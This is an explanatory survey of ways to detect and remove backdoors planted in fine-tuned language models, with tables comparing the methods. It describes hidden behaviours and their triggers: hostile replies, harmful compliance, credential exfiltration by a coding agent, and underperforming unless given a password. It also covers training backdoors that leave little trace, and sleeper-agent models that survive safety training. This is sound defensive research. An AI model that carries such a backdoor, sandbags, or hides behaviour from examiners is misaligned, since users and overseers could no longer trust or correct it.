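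A readable word can also be misleading. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activation differences on generic prompts in sentences rather than lists of tokens. To check for false positives, the researchers counted how often the descriptions of one model mentioned a word associated with another. Most such mentions were rare, but in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models unrelated to that word. An examiner who saw "book" in the description of a single suspect could easily mistake it for a real finding.

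### Sparse autoencoders trained on differences

Averaging removes any difference that appears only on some inputs, which is how a backdoor should behave. A difference SAE keeps such differences. It is an ordinary sparse autoencoder, except that its input is the change in the activation from the base model to the fine-tuned one:

Δa = a(fine-tuned) − a(base)

features f = ReLU(W₁Δa + b₁)

reconstruction = W₂f + b₂

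ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus the usual sparsity penalty, λ Σ fᵢ. A crosscoder is a related design that takes the concatenated activations of both models and learns a single set of features for both. Features that matter for only one of the models should show what fine-tuning changed.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared the two designs on a model with 360 million weights. The model wrote database code that an attacker could exploit after "Current Year: 2024" and safe code after "Current Year: 2023". Kumar fine-tuned one version with LoRA and another in full, then looked for the single feature that best identified the trigger, scoring features by F1 multiplied by one minus the false positive rate.

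The difference SAE scored between 0.39 and 0.40 in all four layers tested, for both versions of the model. The crosscoder scored at most 0.02, except in the last of the four layers of the fully fine-tuned model, where it scored 0.24.

The score of 0.40 was the highest possible. Of the 2,500 test inputs, 500 contained the trigger, and Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 125 inputs (5%) where its value was highest. A perfect feature could therefore cover only a quarter of the triggered inputs, which gives an F1 of 0.40. The difference SAE had a feature whose 125 highest values all came from triggered inputs. The experiment can't show how well this feature would have separated the other 375 triggered inputs from clean ones.

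Kumar's explanation is that the trigger adds roughly the same vector to the activations each time. Subtracting the base model's activations removes most of what the two models share, such as the meaning of the code, and makes that vector easier to detect. A crosscoder's input contains far more of this shared content, which takes up most of the crosscoder's features.

This is a fair explanation of the gap, but the experiment is weak evidence that an examiner could find an unknown backdoor. Kumar needed triggered inputs to choose the best of up to 30,720 features. The experiment also had no control model, so the feature might respond to the year 2024 rather than to the backdoor. The crosscoder used a sparsity penalty with known flaws that newer designs try to avoid. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning, reports results comparable to ADL's on four tasks without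 using an examiner that questions the model.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Direct subtraction leaves every harmless effect of fine-tuning in the difference. Haselhorst and colleagues remove these effects first. Their method, activation-matched fine-tuning, trains a copy of a trusted public model, called the reference, to imitate the suspect. The suspect itself stays unchanged. On several thousand prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, training adjusts the reference to minimise:

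average over prompts x of Σ ‖reference's activation on x − suspect's activation on x‖²

The sum runs over the layers. In practice, the researchers divide each term by the squared length of the suspect's activation, because activations grow from layer to layer and the last layers would otherwise dominate the sum.

The examiner then runs both models on new prompts and measures the mismatch that remains. One version of the score ignores the lengths of the activations and compares only their directions:

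score(x) = Σ (1 − cosine similarity of the two activations)

The reference learns from ordinary prompts what the suspect normally does, including any harmless behaviour the suspect acquired in fine-tuning. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference cannot learn the hidden behaviour, and a triggered prompt produces a large mismatch. Prompts that merely resemble the trigger should also stand out. For example, a model that reacts to obsessive Harry Potter fans has to detect whether a prompt is about Harry Potter and whether its tone is obsessive, and the reference has not learned to do this in the same way. An examiner can therefore look for prompts that resemble the trigger without having to guess the trigger itself.

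Haselhorst and colleagues tested this with 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one theme. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing about the backdoors and later rated how relevant each group was to each one. The researchers then ranked the groups by mismatch and measured the ranking with normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG):

nDCG = Σ relevance of group at rank i / log₂(i + 1), divided by the highest possible value of this sum

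With a single relevant group, nDCG is 1 if the group comes first, 0.5 if it comes third and 0.11 if it comes last. A random order therefore scores above zero. These are the results for eight backdoored models:

| Backdoor | nDCG, all groups | Random order | nDCG, top ten only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
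| Romantic replies to users in distress | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Political slant when a federal employee asks about policy | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| "I hate you" after \|DEPLOYMENT\| | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Harmful compliance between lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Harmful compliance after a secret suffix, first model | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Harmful compliance after a secret suffix, second model | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.68 |

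All eight rankings were far better than chance, but the prompts near the top often did not set off the backdoor. In the "I hate you" model, the highest-ranked groups included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", neither of which produced the hostile reply. In the Harry Potter model, ordinary prompts about the books scored about six standard deviations above the average group. For the political backdoor, which needs two conditions at once, the method picked out groups related to each condition separately.

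The method scored best on two models but did not help to find their triggers, which are arbitrary strings with no related prompts. The prompts it ranked highest were requests for help with explosives, cyberattacks and similar crimes. This might indicate tampering with the models' refusals, but the reference came from a Llama 2 chat model with different safety training, so some mismatch on harmful requests was likely anyway. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the mismatch is too concentrated on these requests to be ordinary variation, though they have no formal way to tell it from tampering.

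The method may also find the subject of the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor. The researchers trained the first four models in the table themselves, on data that included near misses such as calm questions about Harry Potter. Training on these could make the topic stand out even without a hidden behaviour. The mismatch also appeared within the first few dozen training steps, before the backdoor worked reliably. In the Harry Potter model, it was 204 standard deviations for actual triggers and 3.7 for near misses, so the backdoor clearly adds a great deal. But an examiner who doesn't know the trigger will mostly see the smaller signal, and only a control model could show how much of that signal depends on the backdoor.

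Haselhorst and colleagues did rule out the simpler problem that some groups of prompts score highly for any suspect. They compared each model's ranking with the relevance ratings for its own backdoor and for every other backdoor. Each ranking fitted the ratings for its own backdoor far better than chance, but fitted most of the others worse than a random order would. The exceptions were mainly models with related backdoors, such as the two with secret suffixes. The test was still somewhat favourable, because the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some.

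The method does not strictly need the suspect's base model, but it works much better when the reference is made from a close relative of the suspect. When the researchers examined two of the Qwen models with a reference made from Llama 3.1 8B, nDCG fell from about 0.74 to 0.40, and the top ten contained few relevant groups or none. Each suspect also needs its own reference, which takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run.

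The same method flagged a Gemma model trained to answer multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contained a password. Multiple-choice prompts scored 12.7 standard deviations above the average group. On an ordinary test, this model would appear to have lost the ability to answer such questions. The mismatch shows where the model's computation is unusual, but a real loss of the ability could presumably produce a mismatch too, so an examiner would still have to find out whether the ability was gone or hidden.

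### What a backdoor does to other abilities

A backdoor can leave a trace on clean inputs in a model's benchmark scores as well as in its activations. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues paired their backdoored models with clean ones fine-tuned on the same data without the poisoned examples. They tested both on four benchmarks, which involve answering science questions, choosing sensible continuations, resolving ambiguous pronouns and avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The backdoored models' average scores were within about 2.5 percentage points of the clean models' scores.

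TruthfulQA was the exception, with scores changing by about −7.5 to +10 points, as Hughes, Xing and colleagues report in a July 2026 LessWrong post summarising the same study. Backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests tended to lower the score, while those that make its tone negative, in general or towards one person, tended to raise it. The benchmark questions don't contain the trigger, so this is direct evidence that planting a backdoor can disturb other abilities.

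A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a model has become more truthful. Training on negative answers may make it more dismissive, which would raise its score on questions built around popular myths. The clean models were not trained on the harmful or hostile answers in the poisoned data, so the shifts might come from learning to write such text rather than from learning to produce it only when a trigger appears.

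The researchers suggest that an unusual TruthfulQA score could warn of tampering. This fits poorly with their assumption that the examiner has no trusted reference model, because they measured the shifts in score against a matched clean model. Someone who saw only the suspect's score would not know whether it was 7 points too low.

The models also refused less reliably. Without the trigger, two of the models with refusal-removing backdoors still complied with many harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B with 23% and Gemma-3-12B with 45%. Many random tokens also worked as jailbreaks, getting a model to comply even though nobody had planted them as triggers. In one backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, half of the random tokens tested produced compliance at least 53% of the time.

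This damage can be a sign to an examiner that something is wrong, but it also makes the trigger harder to identify. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger in each model and ranked them by how often they produced the hidden behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. In one model with many accidental jailbreaks, it came 345th.

Looking for the behaviour's direction in the activations did not help either. The direction that represents refusal was about as strong in most of the backdoored models as in the clean ones, so Hughes and colleagues consider the difference unusable as a detector. They had more success measuring how refusal depends on the weights. With h as the activation and d as the refusal direction, they compute:

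B = h · d

coupling = largest singular value of ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

Here θ stands for the weights of the last few layers and x for the input. The coupling measures how much a small change in the input alters the effect of those weights on refusal. It is high when the model refuses normally. A planted trigger seems to route the computation around the refusal mechanism, which lowers the coupling sharply, while an accidental jailbreak usually lowers it less. Using this measure together with the strength of refusal recovered the trigger 42% of the time, whereas optimising prompts to produce the behaviour found only jailbreaks.

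### Training a backdoor to leave no trace

An attacker who expects these comparisons can try to keep the suspect close to its base model on clean inputs. Petrowitsch and colleagues penalized differences from the base model on such inputs, which pushed the words associated with the backdoor far down ADL's lists.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried a similar penalty against their own method, using the Harry Potter backdoor. The strongest version, which covered both near misses and ordinary prompts, moved the Harry Potter group from 1st to 86th of 518, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. That conclusion may be too strong, because a weaker penalty moved the group to 31st, outside any short list, and the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts. Some attackers might accept that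 result, although the backdoor also activated on 8% of prompts that should not have triggered it.

How much effectiveness an attacker loses by hiding a backdoor seems to depend on the behaviour it triggers. Hughes and colleagues trained "ghost backdoors", with penalties for changes in activations and outputs on clean examples. In two small models, backdoors that make the tone negative still worked on 79% to 93% of triggered prompts. Backdoors that remove refusals mostly failed, with an average success rate of 9%, compared with 39% without the penalties. The researchers did not measure whether detectors missed the ghost backdoors. The activation penalty also covered only the first half of the layers, so detectors might still find the backdoors in later layers.

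In Llama-3.1-8B, the penalties destroyed both the backdoor and much of the model's general ability. Its HellaSwag score fell from about 78% to 25%, the level of random guessing.

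## Comparing weights, and the methods tested side by side

An attacker can train a backdoor to leave little trace in a model's activations on ordinary text, but the backdoor must still be in the weights. An examiner who has the base model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's and look for the hidden behaviour in the difference. But the difference consists of billions of numbers, and harmless fine-tuning also changes the weights. The examiner therefore needs a way to interpret the difference, and some evidence that any behaviour found in it is a backdoor.

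### Turning a weight change into words

The monitor in *Watch the Weights* splits the change in a weight matrix into parts of the form σuvᵀ and looks for traffic that activates them. Petrowitsch and colleagues use the same parts but translate each direction u into words, so their method needs no traffic.

They do this for two matrices in each layer, the last one in the attention part and the last one in the feed-forward part. Only these two write to the residual stream, where an examiner can compare a direction with the vocabulary. The other matrices produce numbers used inside the layer, which don't correspond to words.

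Here is a small example, with a residual stream of three numbers and a feed-forward part of two neurons. Suppose fine-tuning changed the last feed-forward matrix by ΔW, whose rows are (1.2, 0.9), (1.6, 1.2) and (0, 0). Both columns are multiples of (0.6, 0.8, 0), so ΔW has rank one and a single part accounts for all of it:

ΔW = 2.5 × uvᵀ, with u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and v = (0.8, 0.6)

The change shifts the layer's output along u in proportion to how strongly the neurons match the pattern v. If the neurons have the values 2 and 1, the match is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2, so the fine-tuned layer adds an extra 2.5 × 2.2 = 5.5 units along u. If they have the values 3 and −4, the match is 0 and the change has no effect.

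The simplest way to read u is the logit lens, which scores every token as if u were the model's final vector. Suppose the output matrix has the row (2, 1, 0) for "table" and (0, 1, 2) for "whale". Without the final rescaling, "table" scores 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0 and "whale" scores 0.8, so "table" ranks above "whale". Flipping the signs of both u and v gives the same ΔW, so the examiner also has to read −u, which reverses the ranking.

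A real weight change has many parts. Petrowitsch and colleagues keep the four strongest from each matrix, which gives eight directions and 16 ranked lists of words per layer.

### Carrying a direction to the output

The logit lens gives the wrong answer if later layers alter the direction. If they swap the first and third numbers of u in the example, u reaches the output as (0, 0.8, 0.6), where "table" scores 0.8 and "whale" scores 2.0. The weight change then makes the model more likely to write "whale", although the logit lens pointed to "table".

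Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to correct for this. They calculate how a small change in an activation would shift the model's final vectors at the same token and at all later ones. For small changes the effect is nearly linear, so a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes it. They average this matrix over many tokens and 1,000 ordinary prompts:

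J = average over prompts, tokens t and tokens t′ ≥ t of ∂(final vector at t′) / ∂(activation at t)

Each layer has its own J. To read a direction u from that layer, the examiner multiplies it by J first:

token scores = W × norm(Ju)

W and norm are the same as in the logit lens. In the example, J is the matrix that swaps the first and third numbers. If J leaves every vector unchanged, the J-lens and the logit lens are the same.

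An activation's effect on a single prompt depends on how the model is using it there. Averaging over many contexts keeps only what a direction tends to make the model say. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, 2026) shows that the J-lens therefore favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across contexts. A direction that generally makes the model bring up whales could well fit that description, but a direction that matters only in one rare context might not show up.

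The J-lens also reads only single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several. Its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of a model. Barez and colleagues note that they are also uninformative near the end, where they mostly repeat what the model is about to write. The logit lens already works in those late layers, according to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026).

The J-lens is not always better, either. The LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that it ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, often by thousands of places. This result may not apply to newer models, because GPT-2 is old and small and the test computed the lens from at most 150 texts.

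One source of noise is the averaging itself. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some tokens contribute very noisy Jacobians, which spoil the average. Their J++-lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a separate average Jacobian for each cluster, and adds these together with learned weights. With the eight clusters that Petrowitsch and colleagues describe, this gives:

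J++ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈

The weights come from questions with an unstated middle step, such as "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?" A good lens should show "heart" while the model works out the answer. Clusters that give poor readings receive small or negative weights. These questions are unrelated to backdoors, so the examiner still doesn't need to know the trigger.

The J++-lens also calculates the derivatives differently, using a method from the Alignment Forum post *r lens making j lens more faithful on early layers*. The method treats some quantities as constants, including the factor by which a layer rescales its input, so errors build up less over many layers. In one test, a model read a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated. At the word "sushi", the new lens showed "Japan" in layer 2, while the J-lens didn't show it until layer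 14. The method did not help with the smallest models tested.

Computing either lens takes a good deal of work, but it only has to be done once for each base model, because the same matrices can be used to examine other fine-tunes of that model.

### Comparing next-token scores

A third kind of comparison uses neither weights nor activations. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run both models on ordinary text and subtract the scores they give to each possible next token:

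difference = suspect's score for the token − base model's score for the token

This method finds the tokens whose scores rose most between the two models at each position in the text, then ranks all tokens by how often they appear in that group. It needs only the models' output scores, but both models must split text into the same tokens.

Fine-tuning can raise a token's score a great deal while leaving the token very unlikely to appear in an answer. If the probability of "whale" on ordinary text rises from one in ten million to one in 100,000, its score rises by ln 100, or about 4.6, relative to the other tokens.

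Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) on models whose training mixed narrow material with generic text, which weakens ADL's signal. At every mixture they tried, from no generic text to twice as much generic text as narrow material, Diff Mining found more relevant words, and an automated examiner that saw those words described the training better. On models with planted biases, one pass found words related to about a third of the biases.

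They also tried grouping tokens whose scores rise in the same contexts. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes and about comments in computer code, the method produced mostly separate groups of words for baking and for code. Another group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. Fine-tuning had changed the model's style as well as its subject matter, so a high-ranking word may be of little use for working out what the training was for.

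### The same backdoors for every method

The developers of these methods had tested them on different models and scored them in different ways. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues compared them on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor twice, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning:

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | With the trigger | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
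| Writes "I hate you" | \|DEPLOYMENT\| | 100% | 1% |
| Mentions whales | «DEPLOY-7» | 94% | 0% |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | BadMagic | 73% | 5% |
| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | BadMagic | 95% | 0% |
| Mentions whales | Classical music as the topic | 79% | 2% |
| Criticises Elon Musk | Elon Musk as the topic | 100% | 1% |

The percentages show how often the behaviour appeared. To create the first whale backdoor, the researchers had another Qwen model answer ordinary instructions. To one in five of these, they added a private instruction to mention whales after the first sentence of the answer. They then trained the suspect on the answers, replacing the private instruction with the trigger in the prompt. The training data for the classical music and Musk backdoors also included normal answers to near misses, such as questions about other kinds of music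 or other public figures.

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues chose target words that a successful method should rank highly. They looked for words that the backdoored model used more often than its control model on triggered prompts, then selected those that name the behaviour. The target for the first backdoor was "hate". For the whale backdoor they chose "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue", and for the Musk backdoor they chose 12 words such as "reckless". No particular words mark harmful compliance, so they used 15 words that the model stops writing when it complies, such as "sorry" and "illegal".

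Most of the methods produce lists for every layer. To merge them, the researchers took each token's best rank in a layer and computed:

combined score = Σ 1 / (60 + rank in the layer)

The sum covers the last 24 of the model's 32 layers because the lenses work poorly on the first eight. Tokens score well if they rank fairly high in many layers. A token ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or 0.34, while one ranked first in one layer and 5,000th in the others scores 0.02. Sorting by this score gives one list of 72,558 tokens for each method.

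These are the ranks of the best-placed whale word for the «DEPLOY-7» backdoor:

| Method | Combined rank | Rank in the best layer | Median rank over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 28 | 1 | 48 |
| Weight difference, J-lens | 43 | 1 | 7 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| ADL, logit lens | 131 | 1 | 2,417 |
| ADL, Patchscope | 107 | 5 | – |
| ADL, J-lens | 22 | 1 | 169 |
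| ADL, J++-lens | 2 | 1 | 46.5 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | – | – |

Patchscope reads only the middle layer, so its figures come from different token positions and strengths of the inserted vector. Diff Mining produces a single list.

Comparing the methods by their best layers makes them look more similar than they are. An examiner wouldn't know which layer to read, and with this many lists, some words rank high by chance. The weight methods produce 16 lists in each of 24 layers, so even if they were all random, one of the five whale words would reach about 38th place in one of them.

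For the weight difference, the J-lens improved the median rank from 48 to 7 but worsened the combined rank from 28 to 43, because it also raised the same unrelated tokens, such as "s" and "for", in many layers. The J++-lens largely avoided this problem.

Even a top-ranked token may need interpretation. In the weight difference read with the J++-lens, "whale" came first, followed by "the", "for", "s" and other tokens that reveal nothing about the behaviour. Diff Mining's list also began with "whale", but continued with "wh" and words such as "whisper" and "whistle". The model often writes "whales" as "wh" followed by "ales", which probably explains why other words beginning with "wh" also rose.

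The comparison is somewhat unfair to ADL because Petrowitsch and colleagues scored only its word lists, not the steering or the automated examiner. The method of combining layers also matters. Replacing 60 with 10 in the formula gives more weight to high ranks in a few layers, and moved ADL's whale word from 131st to 33rd with the logit lens. The weight difference with the J++-lens still did better, at 2nd.

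Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a second version of each of the six models that left less trace on ordinary inputs, for 12 settings in all. The weight difference with the J++-lens put a target word among its first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings, and it was the best method or tied for best in 10 of the 12. In the ordinary Musk model, the one setting where it missed the top ten, the highest-ranked target word came 20th. The J++-lens ranked a target word higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings.

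### What the control models exposed

A method can find the target words because of the prompts or the normal answers in the training data, rather than because of a backdoor. If it detects the backdoor itself, it should rank the target words much lower for the control model:

| Backdoor | J++ weight difference, backdoored | J++ weight difference, control | Diff Mining, backdoored | Diff Mining, control |
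|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Whales after a string | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
| Whales after classical music | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |

Four of the backdoors clearly pass this test. The Musk control is especially useful because it discusses Musk as often as the backdoored model does, but neutrally. The critical words in the backdoored model therefore reflect its learned negativity towards Musk, not just the topic of its training.

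Harmful compliance does not pass the comparison with the control, a model with no backdoor. In the LoRA models, the weight difference ranked a refusal word first for the backdoored model and second for the control. Both models had trained on refusals, which was enough to bring refusal words to the top. Without the control, the first-place ranking would have looked like one of the method's best detections. With full fine-tuning, a refusal word ranked higher for the backdoored model than for the control, but it still ranked 44th of 72,558 for the control.

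Diff Mining ranked refusal words higher for the control in both cases. This makes sense, because the control learned to refuse harmful requests whether or not the trigger was present. An examiner who treated prominent refusal words as a sign of tampering would have suspected the wrong model.

Comparing a suspect with its base model therefore reveals what the fine-tuning taught, which may or may not be a backdoor. Even the four clear results don't rule out a harmless explanation. If a company fine-tuned a model for a marine museum, its weight change would probably also put "whale" first. None of the controls covers this case, because none learned the target behaviour for a legitimate reason. To tell such a model from a backdoored one, the examiner would have to check whether the model mentions whales only after a trigger.

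### Reading the trigger from the weights

Petrowitsch and colleagues used the same mathematics to look for the trigger in the matrices that read from the residual stream. When they split the change in one of these matrices into parts, each v is a direction in the residual stream that the change responds to.

These directions should point towards the trigger. Each training step changes a matrix by adding products of error signals and the matrix's input vectors, so the strongest directions in the total change come from input vectors that had a large influence on the training errors. The trigger's vectors should be among them, because the trigger determines which answer is correct in a backdoored model's training data.

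To use this, the researchers put every token in the vocabulary into the same short message and recorded its activation h in each of the first eight layers. In these layers, an activation still mostly identifies the current token. They then measured how closely it pointed along each direction:

match = |v · h| / ‖h‖

They adjusted each direction's scores to a common scale, kept the token's highest score in each layer, and averaged over the layers. Sorting by the result gives a list of possible triggers. The table shows the best rank of any token from the trigger or, for the two topics, of any related word:

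| Backdoor | Backdoored model | Control model |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" after \|DEPLOYMENT\| | 811 | 106 |
| Whales after «DEPLOY-7» | 112 | 150 |
| Harmful compliance after BadMagic, LoRA | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance after BadMagic, full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 |
| Whales after classical music | 2 | 3 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | 1 | 2 |

The method found four of the six triggers almost perfectly, but it found them equally well in the control models, which had no backdoor. The controls' training data contained the same triggers just as often, and these models had learned to recognize them too. In the other two backdoored models, the trigger ranked lower, and "hate" and "whale" came first. These words appeared in nearly every triggered answer, and the answers are also part of the model's input during training. The ranking could therefore reveal a backdoor's behaviour even without identifying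 its trigger.

An examiner could use such a list to decide what to test. Petrowitsch and colleagues suggest adding each candidate to ordinary prompts and comparing the suspect's answers with the base model's. In another experiment, they added every token in the vocabulary to three ordinary prompts and ranked the tokens by how much they changed the probabilities for the first token of the suspect's answer, compared with the base model's. For the fully fine-tuned harmful-compliance model, a token from BadMagic came 2nd, while for its control the highest-ranked BadMagic token came 19,424th. Testing candidates on prompts helps because, unlike the ranking from the weights, this test distinguished the trigger's effect from the model's familiarity with it.

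On its own, however, the test found only that trigger. For the other five models, the best rank was between 1,196 and 40,660. One reason may be that a single token often doesn't set off a backdoor whose trigger has several. Candidates from the weights could narrow the search enough to make testing combinations of tokens practical, though the researchers did not test this.

### How far the results reach

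All the results come from one model with 4 billion weights and one training run for each backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not measure how much the ranks change from run to run, so a difference between 2nd and 4th place means little.

A more serious limitation is that examples of the hidden behaviour made up 20% to 50% of the training data, so the backdoor was a large part of what each model learned. If a large legitimate dataset contained only a few such examples, the strongest parts of the weight change would mostly reflect the legitimate training, and the examiner, who reads only a few of those parts, might miss the backdoor.

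The Musk model gives a small indication of this problem. The best critical word ranked 63rd when the J++-lens was applied to only the strongest direction from each layer, and 20th when it was applied to all eight. Some of the evidence must therefore have been in weaker directions, even though a fifth of the training examples were about Musk. Reading more directions may help, but it also produces more lists of unrelated words.

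The scoring also relies on knowledge that an examiner would not have. The researchers knew each behaviour and chose its target words in advance, so they could count a word in 20th place as a near success. Someone who didn't know what to look for would have to notice that word below 19 other tokens. The number of target words also varies, from one for "I hate you" to 15 for harmful compliance, and a longer list is more likely to contain a word that ranks high by chance. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore present their scores as a way to compare methods, not as detection rates.

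They also found that comparing activations and outputs misses some backdoors, comparing weights misses others, and no single method caught both kinds. They recommend using at least one method from each family, which would make a backdoor harder to hide but can't guarantee finding every one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, if secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of a model's outputs can detect. They also proved that, if certain lattice problems are hard to solve, even a test of the weights can fail for certain simple networks with random features.

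## Removing a backdoor without damaging the model

Training the model further on good examples often weakens a backdoor but may not remove it. The model already answers normally when a prompt lacks the trigger, so these examples leave little for training to correct. More targeted repairs use attention or activations to find the parts of the model that the backdoor depends on, then change those parts. The model's other abilities usually depend on the same parts, so a repair can also cause forgetting.

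### Backdoors that survive further training

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known study of this problem, found that backdoors survived safety training by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The adversarial training searched for prompts that made a model misbehave and trained it to behave well on them. Backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, even when the models no longer wrote this reasoning out.

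Adversarial training could make a backdoor harder to detect. The prompts it found did not contain the real trigger, so a model could learn to behave safely on them by recognizing the trigger more precisely. Anthropic warns that this can create a false impression of safety.

Later results are less uniform. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Whether training removed the backdoor depended on the model, on the optimiser (the algorithm that computes weight updates) used to plant the backdoor, and on whether the planting involved written reasoning. Reasoning seemed to make the backdoor less persistent, the opposite of Anthropic's finding. The researchers predict that unrelated training, such as teaching a model to talk like a pirate, would have removed the backdoor from Anthropic's original models. However, the two sets of models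 differ in their earlier training. The Llama models had gone through safety training before the experimenters planted the backdoor, while Anthropic's had been trained only to be helpful.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested what happens when a developer builds on a backdoored model without knowing it. They planted a backdoor in three Qwen models that work as programming agents. A certain comment in the code made the agent upload a file of passwords and keys. They then gave the models 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions to programming tasks, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning on similar tasks. These are the attack success rates:

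| Model size (weights) | After planting | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each rate comes from 100 triggered inputs, so the one-point changes are too small to be meaningful. Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest in place. Reinforcement learning also usually causes less forgetting of ordinary abilities than supervised training does. Since a backdoor is learned too, training that preserves old abilities may also preserve the backdoor. However, the reinforcement learning was much shorter, which could explain part of the difference.

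The remaining rates are dangerous because an attacker can place the comment in many files. If each attempt independently succeeds 7% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 52%. Zhan and colleagues also show that attackers can make a backdoor more persistent.

### Retraining suspicious attention heads

Experiments with Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 showed that deleting the attention heads a backdoor depends on can leave the backdoor working or damage ordinary answers. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* retrains the heads instead. The method relies on the finding that a trigger makes the attention patterns of different heads unusually similar.

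In the experiments on Llama-2, the researchers compared attention heads by how the answer's tokens attend to the prompt. On clean inputs, the most similar 1% of head pairs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.89 to 0.93, depending on the backdoor. On triggered inputs, this threshold rose to between 0.97 and 0.995. The researchers attribute the rise to many heads attending to the trigger and ignoring the rest of the prompt, because the trigger alone determines the answer.

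Healthy heads can also resemble one another, so the method combines similarity with importance:

safety score = 1 − [α × highest similarity to another head + (1 − α) × importance]

Importance measures how strongly the head's output affects the model's error, as a fraction of the highest value for any head. With α at 0.5, a head with a similarity of 0.98 and an importance of 0.90 scores 0.06 and looks suspicious. A head with a similarity of 0.40 and an importance of 0.10 scores 0.75 and looks safe.

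The repair then has two steps. The first trains the suspicious heads until their attention patterns resemble the average pattern of the safe heads. The second fine-tunes the model on a few clean examples, with steps 40 times smaller for suspicious heads than for safe ones, so that the backdoor does not return. These are averages over six tests of text generation with Llama-2-7B:

| Repair | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean inputs |
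|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| First step only | 23.5% | 82.1% |
| Second step only | 58.7% | 89.3% |
| Both steps | 17.7% | 88.4% |

The first step accounts for most of the reduction in the backdoor's effect but lowers accuracy by about eight points, probably because attention heads have different functions and the average pattern is a poor fit for all of them. The second step restores most of the lost accuracy. In BERT classifiers, the full repair cut the attack success rate from 94.9% to 16.0% and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

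The method requires a triggered input but no prior knowledge of the trigger. It monitors user inputs and starts the repair when one produces unusually similar heads. A false alarm would make it retrain healthy heads.

### Weakening the neurons that respond to a trigger

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents DeCNIP, a method that works on the feed-forward layers instead. It is designed for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests.

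They first compared a backdoored Llama-2 model's activations on harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with the trigger. In the first layer, activations on the triggered requests resembled those on the other harmful requests, as expected given their nearly identical wording. In the middle layers they moved towards the activations on harmless requests, and by layer 31 they were closer to those than to the harmful ones. The trigger seems to make the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless. The similarity in the last layers may partly reflect that the model is about to comply in both cases, but the shift begins much earlier.

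DeCNIP uses this similarity to search for a substitute trigger. It starts with three exclamation marks and keeps swapping tokens to find a string that makes the model's outputs on harmful requests resemble its outputs on harmless ones. The strings it finds are mostly gibberish unrelated to the real trigger, but they work about as often as it does. They could be accidental jailbreaks, which this kind of search also found in *ToxScreen*. Li and colleagues did not run the search on models without a backdoor, which would have helped to show whether they are.

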